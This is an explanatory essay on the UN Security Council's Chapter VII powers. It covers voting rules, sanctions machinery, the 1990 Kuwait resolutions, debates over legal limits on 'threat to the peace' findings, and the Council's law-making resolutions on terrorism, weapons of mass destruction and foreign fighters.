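# The UN Security Council's Chapter VII Powers and Global Threats

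## What can the Security Council do under Chapter VII?

Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51) of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, sets out what the UN Security Council may do about threats to international peace. Under it, the Council's fifteen member states can declare that a threat exists, order every other UN member to stop trading with a country, and authorise war. No earlier international body had such powers. The council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could only recommend military action, and member governments insisted that its decisions did not bind them. At the conferences that drafted the Charter, the Chinese delegate recalled how powerless the League had been when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and argued for a strong executive body.

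### Who sits on the Council, and how it votes

Five members have permanent seats: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Elected members cannot serve consecutive terms. Until a 1965 amendment, the Council had eleven seats, six of them elected.

The Council's power to bind other states comes from two articles outside Chapter VII. In Article 24, the UN's members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf, though it must respect the UN's purposes and principles. In Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. A Council decision therefore binds all 193 members, including the 178 that had no vote on it, whereas the General Assembly can only recommend that states act on a war. Under Article 103, Charter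 obligations override conflicting obligations under any other international agreement, so a government that has promised its neighbour free trade must still close the border if the Council orders an embargo.

The verb in each line of a resolution (the Council's formal text) usually shows whether that line is binding. "Decides that all States shall" is an order, while "calls upon" and "recommends" normally leave governments free not to act.

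On anything except procedure, a draft resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. Article 27 requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which, read literally, means all five must vote yes. But the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted the practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore abstain to show its disapproval publicly without blocking a measure, as China and Russia often do.

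Even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, so seven of the ten elected members can block any draft by not voting for it. But the elected members cannot override a veto. In June and September 2025, all ten jointly wrote drafts on the war in Gaza. Fourteen members voted for each, and the United States vetoed both, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

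A permanent member may vote in its own case under Chapter VII. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. Britain abstained in April 1947, for example, when the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take their dispute over the Corfu Channel to the International Court. But under Chapter VII, a permanent member that invades its neighbour can veto both a finding that the invasion is a breach of the peace and sanctions against itself. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the UN would break apart if it tried to enforce a binding order against one of the five permanent members. In effect, the Council can use Chapter VII only against the other 188 members, except those that a permanent member chooses to protect.

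Even the duty of a party to a dispute to abstain on Chapter VI decisions has little effect today. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments to resolution 2774, an American text on Russia's own war in Ukraine. One of the amendments would have reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty. Security Council Report describes the resolution as a short text imploring a swift end to the conflict, and one could well read it as a Chapter VI decision on which Russia had to abstain.

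### From a finding to the use of force

Under Article 39, the Council must determine that a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists before it can enforce anything. The Charter defines none of these terms. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, lists situations that have qualified, including wars between states, internal conflicts with regional effects, and general dangers such as terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the traffic in small arms. The finding matters greatly to the state concerned because Article 2(7), which otherwise keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

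Once the Council has made the finding, it can recommend or order measures, and it has considerable choice about how far to go. Sometimes it only makes a demand. According to the summary in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*, Resolution 2817 of March 2026 determined that Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan were a serious threat to international peace and security, and demanded that Iran halt them.

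Under Article 40, the Council can call for provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, a troop withdrawal or access for humanitarian aid, to stop a situation from getting worse while it decides what to do. These measures do not prejudge who is in the right. But the Council must "duly take account" of a failure to comply, so a state that ignores them gives the Council a reason to take further action.

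The Council imposes sanctions under Article 41, which allows any measure "not involving the use of armed force". The article's examples include cutting economic relations, transport, post and radio, and breaking off diplomatic relations. The Council has used it for comprehensive sanctions, which ban nearly all trade and finance with a country, and for targeted sanctions, such as an arms embargo or a travel ban on a named person. Although the list does not mention them, the Council has also used the article to set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994, and a fund to compensate the victims of an invasion. Article 50 gives a third country that loses heavily by obeying an embargo only the right to consult the Council about its problems.

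Under Article 42, the Council may take "such action by air, sea, or land forces" as is necessary if it considers that peaceful measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be inadequate" mean that the Council need not try sanctions first.

Under Article 51, a state under armed attack may defend itself, and other states may help it, without the Council's permission. They must immediately report their actions to the Council, and the right lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". Lawyers disagree about which measures meet this standard, and so about when the right ends.

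### Why the Council has no army

The drafters intended the Council to have forces it could call on without seeking volunteers. Article 43 commits every member to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call", under special agreements that would set the numbers and types of troops, their readiness and their general location. Article 45 adds air-force contingents held ready for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, was to direct all these forces.

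The obligation depended on the agreements, and no state ever concluded one. In 1947 the Military Staff Committee proposed a plan of 41 articles, but the five powers, by then divided by the Cold War, agreed on only 25. The committee still meets regularly but has little to do. Article 106 was a stopgap under which the five would consult on joint action until the agreements came into force, but after eight decades none has. According to the United Nations guide, no state is obliged to make troops available in a particular situation, and the UN has to negotiate each time it sets up an operation.

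The Council instead authorises others to use force. It reads Article 42 as a power to permit force as well as to use it, and passes a resolution allowing a peacekeeping operation, a regional organisation or a group of willing states to take "all necessary means" (or "measures") for a stated purpose. States and organisations that choose to take part use their own soldiers and, outside UN peacekeeping, their own commanders.

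This has kept the power in use, but a Chapter VII war happens only if some capable state is prepared to fight it. The Council controls the fighting mostly through the terms of its resolution: the purpose, the reporting duties and any expiry date. Resolution 2793 of September 2025, on Haiti, is an example of tighter drafting. It allowed states to turn an existing security mission there into a "Gang Suppression Force" for an initial twelve months, after which the Council had to vote again. Some members still asked who would serve in the force, who would pay and what its rules of engagement would be.

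### Sanctions committees and panels of experts

Sanctions need continuing oversight after the Council votes to impose them, so it creates a committee of all fifteen Council members for each sanctions regime. The committee collects governments' reports on what they have done to comply and handles requests for exemptions. Its chair briefs the full Council and arranges for the experts' findings to be published.

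The committees rely heavily on their chairs, as became clear in 2025, when they had none for five months. Members did not agree on the appointments until 29 May, leaving the longest gap since the Council first recorded such appointments in 1979. In the meantime, each month's Council president could deal with urgent matters if no other member objected, but Security Council Report found that presidents rarely managed to process exemption requests or get expert reports published. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, who chaired two of the committees, complained afterwards that the shortened year had hindered planning and caused meetings to clash.

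Panels of experts, which are small groups of independent specialists, investigate violations and report them to the committee. The Council renews a panel's mandate separately from the sanctions and usually sets it to run a little longer. In July 2026, for example, the Council extended its measures against armed groups in the Central African Republic to 31 July 2027 and the panel's mandate to 31 August 2027. Neither the committee nor the panel can force a government to comply. When a panel documents a shipment of arms, it is up to the state whose port they are in to seize them.

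### Kuwait, August to November 1990

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 set off the fullest run through this machinery, in just under four months.

The Council voted the same day. In resolution 660 (1990), it cited Articles 39 and 40, determined that there was "a breach of international peace and security", and demanded, as a provisional measure, that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to the positions it had held on 1 August. It also called on the two countries to begin negotiations. Fourteen members, including Cuba, voted in favour, and Yemen did not take part in the vote.

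Four days later the Council imposed Article 41 measures in resolution 661 (1990), though the resolution cites only Chapter VII as a whole. It determined that Iraq had failed to comply, and decided that all states "shall prevent" imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, as well as sales and transfers of funds to them. The embargo also covered contracts already signed, but exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The same resolution created a committee of all Council members to monitor the embargo and told states not to recognise any regime that Iraq might install. It also affirmed Kuwait's right of self-defence, which made it harder to argue that the sanctions had suspended that right. The vote was thirteen to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The embargo continued for twelve years after the war and did serious harm to Iraqi civilians.

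One of several resolutions passed in between declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void, by 15 votes to 0 according to Hansard for 15 October 1990. On 25 August, resolution 665 (1990) let states with warships in the area stop vessels and inspect their cargo, again by thirteen votes with the same two abstentions. It called for the navies to coordinate using the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate", one of the few times the committee has come close to taking part in a real operation.

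On 29 November the Council adopted resolution 678 (1990), which gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply by 15 January 1991. If Iraq did not, states working with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce resolution 660 and the later ones, and to restore peace and security in the area. The resolution does not mention war or Article 42, but according to a list of the Iraq resolutions in the Los Angeles Times, every member of the Council agreed that the phrase "all necessary means" would permit a military strike. The newspaper's report of the vote (1990) stressed that the text allowed force without requiring it.

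Twelve members, including the Soviet Union, voted in favour. Cuba and Yemen voted against, but neither had a veto. China abstained instead of using its veto, which allowed the resolution to pass. The resolution set no end date for the authorisation and gave the Council no role in command. It asked only that the states involved keep the Council "regularly informed". A US-led coalition began bombing in mid-January and had driven Iraq out of Kuwait by the end of February.

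### How often the Council has used Chapter VII

The Council rarely did this before 1990. It found a threat to the peace in Palestine in 1948 and ordered a ceasefire, according to Security Council Report's list of early resolutions. It found breaches of the peace in Korea in 1950 and in the Falkland Islands in 1982. It imposed mandatory sanctions on only two targets in that period, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

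The end of the Cold War changed that. From 1995 to 2024 the Council adopted 1,798 resolutions, of which about 800, or 44 per cent, were under Chapter VII, with between 9 and 42 a year. Many of these were renewals, and one crisis can produce a Chapter VII resolution every year for decades, so the total overstates how often the Council has taken on a new threat.

The Council has recently adopted fewer resolutions of any kind. It passed 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only 61.4 per cent of them were unanimous, compared with 83.9 per cent in the decade to 2023. It can still authorise force. Besides the Haiti mission, it approved a temporary stabilisation force for Gaza in November 2025, with China and Russia abstaining. On 29 September 2026 it extended the Haiti force by six months, with twelve votes in favour and China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. That resolution was number 2829,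 which makes it only the eighteenth since mid-January.

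## Does the law limit what the Council may call a threat?

The drafters of the Charter deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, some smaller states wanted at least a list of acts that would count as aggression. The majority refused because they preferred to let the Council judge each case. Most delegates were probably thinking of one state attacking another. The Council has since applied Article 39 to a white minority government, a famine, a military coup, a refusal to hand over two suspects and an outbreak of Ebola. No international court has overturned such a finding. Lawyers disagree about whether this is because the Council has stayed within the law or because no court can enforce the law against it.

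### From Rhodesia to Lockerbie

The Council first stretched the term to cover Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. The government had attacked nobody, but in April 1966 the Council found a threat to the peace and authorised Britain to stop tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia to the port of Beira in Mozambique, by force if necessary. In December the Council imposed its first mandatory sanctions, citing Articles 39 and 41 in resolution 232 and banning several kinds of trade with the colony.

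Dean Acheson, a former US Secretary of State, complained that Rhodesia was keeping to itself and that any danger of war came from states that wanted to overthrow its government. He may have been right about the danger, but his objection is legally weak because Article 39 doesn't require the Council to decide who is at fault, only to find that peace is at risk.

Members worded the finding on South Africa more cautiously. In November 1977, a few days after Britain, France and the United States vetoed broader sanctions over apartheid, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 418, its first mandatory embargo against a UN member. It identified South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat. The Council condemned apartheid in the preamble, along with South African attacks on neighbouring states, but did not call apartheid a threat to the peace.

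After the Cold War, Council members became more willing to define threats broadly. In January 1992, the Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government and issued a statement that "non-military sources of instability" in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become threats to peace and security. The statement was not legally binding, but the Council acted on the idea that December. In resolution 794, it determined that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia, where militias were blocking food aid during a famine, was a threat to international peace, and it authorised a US-led force to protect the relief effort. The finding did not mention refugees or danger to Somalia's neighbours.

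There was no war in Haiti. Soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Council imposed an oil and arms embargo in June 1993, and in July 1994 it authorised states to use "all necessary means" to remove the military leaders, with Brazil and China abstaining. In the 1993 resolution, it described the circumstances as "unique and exceptional". Members evidently knew that they were stretching the term "threat" and hoped to avoid setting a precedent. The caveat is somewhat weakened because they had also called the situation in Somalia unique six months before the 1993 resolution.

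The finding against Libya was the most contentious of the period. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In November 1991 a US grand jury indicted two Libyans, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender them, disclose what it knew and pay compensation. Libya claimed the right to try the men itself under the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aircraft. The convention requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite him or to put the case to its own prosecutors, and Libyan law forbade the extradition of Libyans.

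In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to respond fully to the demands. On 3 March Libya sued both countries at the International Court of Justice. The Court finished its first hearings on 28 March, and three days later the Council adopted resolution 748, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions. The Council determined that international peace was threatened by Libya's failure to show by "concrete actions" that it had renounced terrorism, and in particular by its continued failure to answer the demands. The measures, which included a ban on flights and arms sales, were to start on 15 April. The UN Security Council (1992) called on all states, even those outside the UN, to apply them regardless of any earlier treaty, contract or licence. The bombing had happened more than three years earlier, and the Council named Libya's response to it as the threat. After 2001 the Council went further,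 treating terrorism and the spread of weapons as general threats, not tied to a particular country.

### Epidemics and the climate

In all these cases the Council could at least point to a government or an armed group, but it could not in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Council feared that the outbreak could undo the recovery of countries that had only recently emerged from civil war. In resolution 2177, which 130 states co-sponsored, it unanimously determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". This is in effect an Article 39 determination, although the resolution does not cite the article. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It only called on governments to send help and lift their travel restrictions, both of which the affected countries wanted.

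The Council used weaker words for COVID-19, although it killed far more people. It took more than three months to adopt resolution 2532, on 1 July 2020, largely because China and the United States could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization. It called the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". That phrase comes from Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, so the Council made no Article 39 determination. It also did not use Chapter VII, though it demanded a general ceasefire in every conflict on its agenda. The wording seems to have depended more on what the permanent members could accept than on the number of deaths.

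In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change written by Ireland and Niger. Twelve members voted in favour, India also voted against, and China abstained. According to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*, 113 of the UN's 193 members supported the text, which described the effects of climate change as "posing a key risk to global peace, security and stability". Because the draft failed, it produced no Article 39 determination, and "key risk" is not the article's language anyway. The United Nations press release *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* describes the Council as "acting under Chapter VII", which is hard to reconcile with the draft's main aim of making climate risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict.

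Russia objected most to the generality of the draft. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, quoted Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, as opposing a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. But Russia was prepared to discuss the environment in a particular region. Just before the vote, it put forward a rival text on the Sahel that mentioned environmental problems alongside terrorism, according to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts. Opponents also argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate convention. They stressed that all members make decisions there, and by consensus, according to Security Council Report (2022).

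The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* considered some of these objections valid, above all that an unrepresentative Council might later use the link to justify coercion. The draft ordered no coercion, and any sanctions would have needed another vote. But when the Council declares a general condition a threat to the peace, it takes the first legal step towards enforcement against any state that contributes to that condition. The same worry would apply to other general dangers, including dangerous AI development.

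### Two readings of the Charter

In *The Law of the United Nations* (1950), the jurist Hans Kelsen argued that the Charter leaves it entirely to the Council to decide what a threat to the peace is. He also argued that enforcement exists to keep the peace, which may differ from upholding the law. In his view, the Council may therefore coerce a state that has broken no rule. Article 1(1) supports him. It requires the UN to settle disputes "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", but it attaches no such condition to collective measures against threats. Some delegates at the San Francisco conference tried to extend the condition to those measures, but the conference declined.

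Kelsen's successors also argue that the Charter gives no court the power to review the Council, and that if a court had that power, any government facing sanctions could delay them by suing. They see the finding of a threat as a political judgment, much like a government's decision to declare an emergency, and say judges lack the information and authority to second-guess it.

Other lawyers start from the Council's duty under Article 24(2) to respect the UN's purposes and principles. They also point to the rest of Article 25, where members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". Grammatically, that phrase could describe the decisions themselves or only the way in which members must carry them out. On the first reading, a decision that breaches the Charter binds nobody, while on the second the phrase adds little.

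Erika de Wet's *The Chapter VII Powers of the United Nations Security Council* (2004) is one of the fullest accounts of the possible limits. Human rights and self-determination are among the UN's own purposes, so the Council may not ignore them. Good faith rules out a finding that is a cover for another aim. Proportionality requires that measures go no further than needed to address the threat, but this limits the Council's response more than its power to call something a threat.

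The same is true of jus cogens, the small set of norms that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. In 1993 Elihu Lauterpacht, a judge in Bosnia's genocide case against Yugoslavia, considered how a Council arms embargo could conflict with one of these norms. The embargo covered all of Yugoslavia, including Bosnia, which was then trying to defend its population. Lauterpacht reasoned that if the embargo was helping others to commit genocide, Article 103 could not justify it, because that article puts the Charter above other treaties but not above jus cogens. He did not declare the embargo void. In 2022 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, similarly concluded that a binding decision of an international organisation creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with such a norm.

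Unlike a Council order, a finding that a threat exists can hardly require states to take part in genocide or torture, so the main limits on the finding are good faith and the UN's purposes. Since the first of those purposes is to maintain peace, almost any finding the Council sincerely believed would satisfy both limits.

### What judges have made of the question

In 1961 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether members had to share the costs of peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East, which several states, including France and the Soviet Union, had refused to pay. In its advisory opinion *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court held by nine votes to five that members had to pay. It tested the spending by how it related to the UN's purposes. It also held that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine the extent of its own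 powers, and that an action suited to one of the UN's purposes is presumed lawful.

A presumption can be rebutted, so the Court did not give the UN's organs complete freedom. Fitzmaurice, who was in the majority, had no doubt that spending beyond an organ's powers is in principle invalid (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*). But the opinion put the burden on the objecting state and identified no body that could hear its objection. It also did not concern enforcement, since the Court found that neither operation fell under Chapter VII.

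The next opinion concerned Namibia, which South Africa had governed since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, and then asked the Court what this meant for other states. South Africa argued that the Assembly and the Council had exceeded their powers. In a paragraph that both schools of lawyers have quoted ever since, the International Court of Justice (1971) said that it "undoubtedly" had no powers of judicial review over UN organs, but that it would consider the objections because South Africa had raised them in the proceedings. It then rejected them.

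The Court cited a 1947 statement by the UN's Secretary-General that the Council's powers are limited only by the "fundamental principles and purposes" in the Charter's first chapter. It added that Article 25 also covers decisions taken outside Chapter VII. If that is right, the Council can give some binding orders without finding a threat, and a strict definition of "threat to the peace" would protect states less than it seems to. Sanctions and force would still require the finding.

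Libya's case raised the question more directly, because Libya told the International Court of Justice that the Council had called the situation a threat simply as a pretext for avoiding the Montreal Convention. The timing gave the accusation some force. Libya asked for an interim order to stop Britain and the United States from coercing it, but the Court refused by eleven votes to five in April 1992 (*Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention*, 1992). It reasoned that Article 25 obliged both sides to carry out resolution 748, at least prima facie, and that under Article 103 this obligation prevailed over the treaty. The Court left the resolution's definitive legal effect for later and did not examine the claim of a pretext.

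Thomas Franck, an American specialist in UN law, read the order as an implicit claim to a power of review. The Court could have ruled out any relief that required finding a Chapter VII decision unlawful. Instead, he argued, it appeared to accept resolution 748 as a lawful use of the Council's powers, and a court must be able to judge lawfulness to affirm it. He may have read too much into "prima facie", since the order is equally consistent with the Court wanting to postpone the question.

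The Court postponed the question again in 1998. Britain argued that Libya's only real dispute was now with the Council, over which the Court had no jurisdiction, and that resolutions 748 and 883 (a second set of sanctions, from November 1993) had overridden any rights under the treaty. The International Court of Justice (1998) rejected the objection to its jurisdiction by thirteen votes to three, because Libya had filed its case on 3 March 1992, before the Council adopted either resolution. The Council had passed another resolution in January 1992, but it was only a recommendation and so could not bar the claim. By ten votes to six, the judges also refused to dismiss the case as pointless, because they would have had to decide that Libya's treaty rights conflicted with the resolutions and that the resolutions prevailed, which were questions for the full trial. In Hansard (1998), the British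 minister Tony Lloyd likewise said the Court could not settle the effect of the resolutions "as a preliminary issue".

Much of this depended on timing. Britain would have had a far stronger case if the Council had adopted resolution 748 a month earlier, before Libya sued, so a government that expects sanctions has reason to sue before the Council imposes them. The lawsuits never reached a full trial. Libya surrendered the two men in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands, and the parties withdrew the lawsuits in 2003.

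The only court to examine and rule on an Article 39 finding was one that the Council had created. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argued that the Council had no power to set up the tribunal. In August 1995, the Trial Chamber declined to consider this argument. According to the summary in *Chapter VII. Decisions and Advisory Opinions of International Tribunals*, it held that no international court could review such decisions and that the finding of a threat was political and "non-justiciable", meaning unsuited to decision by a court.

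The Appeals Chamber disagreed in October. According to a summary by the tribunal, usually known as the ICTY, judges may assess the lawfulness of the Council's actions when they need to establish their own authority over a case. The judges held that the Council's discretion under Article 39 is wide but must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles, and found that the Council had met this requirement. A war was under way in the former Yugoslavia, and even a purely internal war would have qualified as a threat under the Council's settled practice.

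This decision goes further than any other in supporting the view that the law limits the finding. But it was an easy case, since tens of thousands of people had already died, and the judges would have abolished their own tribunal by ruling the other way. The idea also did not spread. The Council had created the Special Tribunal for Lebanon under Chapter VII to try those accused of killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. In 2012 defence lawyers there argued that the killing had posed no threat to international peace, but the judges held that they had no power to review the Council's finding.

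### What can a state do if it thinks a finding is unlawful?

A state subject to Chapter VII measures cannot sue the Council, because only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice. It can sue another state that is enforcing the measures if a treaty between them gives the Court jurisdiction, as Libya did. It can also try to persuade a majority of the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. The opinion would not bind the Council, but it would make an unlawful finding harder to defend. The Assembly has never asked the Court to rule on a specific Article 39 determination.

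A government's remaining option is to disobey and argue that Article 25 covers only lawful decisions, which is risky if it acts alone. The Council can treat the refusal as grounds for further measures, as it did when it tightened the sanctions on Libya in 1993, and a court is unlikely to rule on the argument in time to help.

A large group of states that defies the Council is harder to punish than a single state. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, to which nearly every African state belonged, resolved that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya from September unless Britain and the United States agreed to try the Lockerbie suspects in a third country. One of its legal grounds was that both countries had voted on the Lockerbie resolutions despite being parties to the dispute. In August the two governments offered a trial in the Netherlands, and the Council promised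 to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived there. Other pressures were also pushing the two governments toward this offer, so the African states' resolution does not fully explain it.

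## Can the Council make law for every state?

When the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq and Libya, it named a country and said what that country had to do. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaida's attacks on the United States, the Council used Chapter VII in a new way. *Resolution 1373* (2001) ordered every state to change its criminal law and banking rules, without naming a target or setting an end date.

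Resolution 1373 on terrorism, adopted in 2001, was the Council's first law-making resolution, meaning one that imposes general duties on all states, is not tied to a single crisis and has no end date. The Council passed similar resolutions on weapons of mass destruction in 2004 and on foreign fighters in 2014 and 2017. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows the Council to make law this way.

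### What resolution 1373 requires

Under resolution 1373, every state must prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts, make it a crime to provide or collect money for them, and freeze the assets of anyone who commits or assists them. States must also deny safe haven to people who finance, plan or commit terrorism, bring them to justice, help with other countries' investigations and control their borders. These duties are the same whether or not a country has ever had a terrorist attack. The Council separately keeps a list of people linked to al-Qaida, but under resolution 1373 each government decides for itself who is a terrorist.

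The Council took much of its text on terrorist funding from a 1999 treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. The treaty needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, and by September 2001 it had four. A state normally takes on treaty duties only by ratifying, often after a vote in its parliament. The Council immediately required every state to criminalise the treaty's central offence, but left out the treaty's description of the violence concerned and its guarantees of fair treatment for the accused.

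The Council did not supply its own definition of terrorism either. UN members had argued for decades over whether the term should cover armed resistance to occupation, or violence by a state's own forces, and adopting a definition would probably have ended the Council's unanimity. In October 2004, a month after the school siege at Beslan in Russia, the Council used resolution 1566 to describe the acts it had in mind as serious violence or hostage-taking that was meant to terrorise the public or coerce a government and was already a crime under existing treaties. It did not tell states to put that description into their laws.

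The United States drafted resolution 1373 and circulated it about two days before the vote. The Council adopted it unanimously on a Friday evening, as the UN announced in *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The meeting lasted about five minutes and included no speeches. The 174 UN members outside the Council had no chance to comment. Few governments wanted to haggle over the wording so soon after the attacks, and several, including China and Russia, were fighting separatists whom they called terrorists. That autumn, Costa Rica's delegate told the General Assembly that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world.

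### How the Council presses states to comply

The same resolution set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and called on every state to report to it within 90 days. The committee read the reports and wrote back with questions. Within a few years every UN member had sent at least one report, a far better response than most UN treaty bodies get. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the committee, assured governments that it was not a tribunal and would not judge them.

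Ambassadors and their staff could not check the laws of nearly 200 countries by themselves, so in March 2004 the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, a body of UN officials that supports the committee, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate (CTED)* (2021). Its experts visit countries that agree to receive them, compare their laws and police practice with resolution 1373, and recommend changes. They also identify governments that need training or money and look for donors. The directorate's mandate expires, unlike the duties it monitors. In December 2025 the United States, which leads the drafting on this subject, proposed extending the mandate to 5 January 2029 without changing the directorate's tasks, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025).

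The Council has not imposed sanctions on any state simply for failing to pass the required laws. Much of the pressure to do so has come from the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. In October 2001 it adopted matching rules on terrorist finance. It publishes the names of countries that fall short. Foreign banks then become wary of dealing with those countries, which is likely to worry a finance minister more than a letter from the committee would.

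### Resolution 1540 and weapons of mass destruction

The Council's second law-making resolution took longer to develop than the first, and more of the process was public. Some writers now suggest it as a model for AI. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The existing weapons treaties had different memberships and mostly covered the actions of governments, not those of private brokers and shippers. The United States had started a scheme in 2003 to intercept suspicious cargo, but it was voluntary and by invitation only, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

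In *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), the Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace. It then imposed three duties on every state:

- to give no support to non-state actors (people or groups acting without a state's lawful authority) that try to obtain or use these weapons or the means of delivering them;
- to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them, or to help or finance others who do;
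- to account for and guard related materials, police their borders, and control exports, including the financing and shipping of them.

The permanent members negotiated the text for months before showing it to the elected members in March 2004. Other governments objected to both the process and the content, and on 22 April the Council held an open debate in which any UN member could speak. Sijie Wang, a Chinese legal scholar, lists nine states that questioned the Council's right to legislate: Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea and Switzerland (Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*).

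India complained that the Council was claiming "new and wider powers of legislation" and proposing both to write the rules and to check that others obeyed them. It asked "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan argued that fifteen states did not represent the membership, and that five of them had nuclear weapons and a veto. Both countries had their own reasons for concern, because they had built nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Council might one day use such powers to impose terms they had refused to accept by treaty. But Switzerland and Mexico, which had no nuclear weapons programme to protect, raised the same point.

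Britain replied that the draft was not legislation, only a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. That is hard to accept, because the text orders all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws". Britain more convincingly told worried delegates that the resolution did not authorise force, and that enforcement would need a further Council decision. According to Wang, the other four permanent members largely ignored the question of the Council's mandate.

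The objectors won some changes. The Council promised that nothing in the resolution would alter states' rights and obligations under the three main weapons treaties, and China got a reference to intercepting ships removed from the text. On 28 April all fifteen members voted in favour, including Algeria and Pakistan. Algeria's ambassador said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted that somebody had to fill an urgent gap.

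The Council initially set up the committee that oversees resolution 1540 for no more than two years. It has since renewed it several times, most recently until November 2032. The committee has weaker tools than the one on terrorism. Its group of experts, in its present form since 2011, may approach a government only if that government asks, and may not tell it which duties to tackle first. In 2011 the Council also asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for governments, but according to the Stimson Center, the committee never produced one. The resolution provides no penalty for a state that does nothing.

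States have put it into effect unevenly. By 2016, 176 had reported to the committee at least once. The committee's checklist that year covered 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each UN member, which is daunting for a small country with one or two officials assigned to the subject. According to the Stimson Center, 47 states have submitted voluntary action plans. A 2020 survey went to 105 officials whom governments had named as contacts for the committee. Only 34 answered, and many of those found reporting difficult or were unsure what their role was.

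These figures measure laws and paperwork, so they are weak evidence of whether a smuggler is now more likely to fail. Still, many states had no export controls on such goods in 2004, and the resolution gave their officials a legal reason to draft some and a place to ask for help.

### Foreign fighters and passenger data

In 2014, Islamic State held large parts of Iraq and Syria and was attracting thousands of recruits from abroad. On 24 September, with President Obama in the chair, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2178. It required all states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad, or try to, to commit terrorist acts or to give or receive terrorist training. States also had to make it a crime to fund or organise such travel, and to stop people from entering or crossing their territory if they had credible information that those people were travelling for these purposes.

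A traveller can commit the offence before anyone has been hurt or any attack planned in detail, so the evidence is mostly about what the traveller intended. Because there is no agreed definition of terrorism, the offence also depends on how a government classifies the group the traveller meant to join.

By December 2017 Islamic State had lost most of its territory, and governments were worried about fighters returning home. In resolution 2396 the Council moved from criminal law to border technology. In 2014 it had only "called upon" states to collect advance passenger information (roughly, the details on a passport) from airlines, but now it decided that they must. It also decided that states must develop the ability to collect and analyse passenger name records, the airline's booking data, which can include the itinerary, contact details and means of payment. It ordered them to build watch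 lists and collect biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs.

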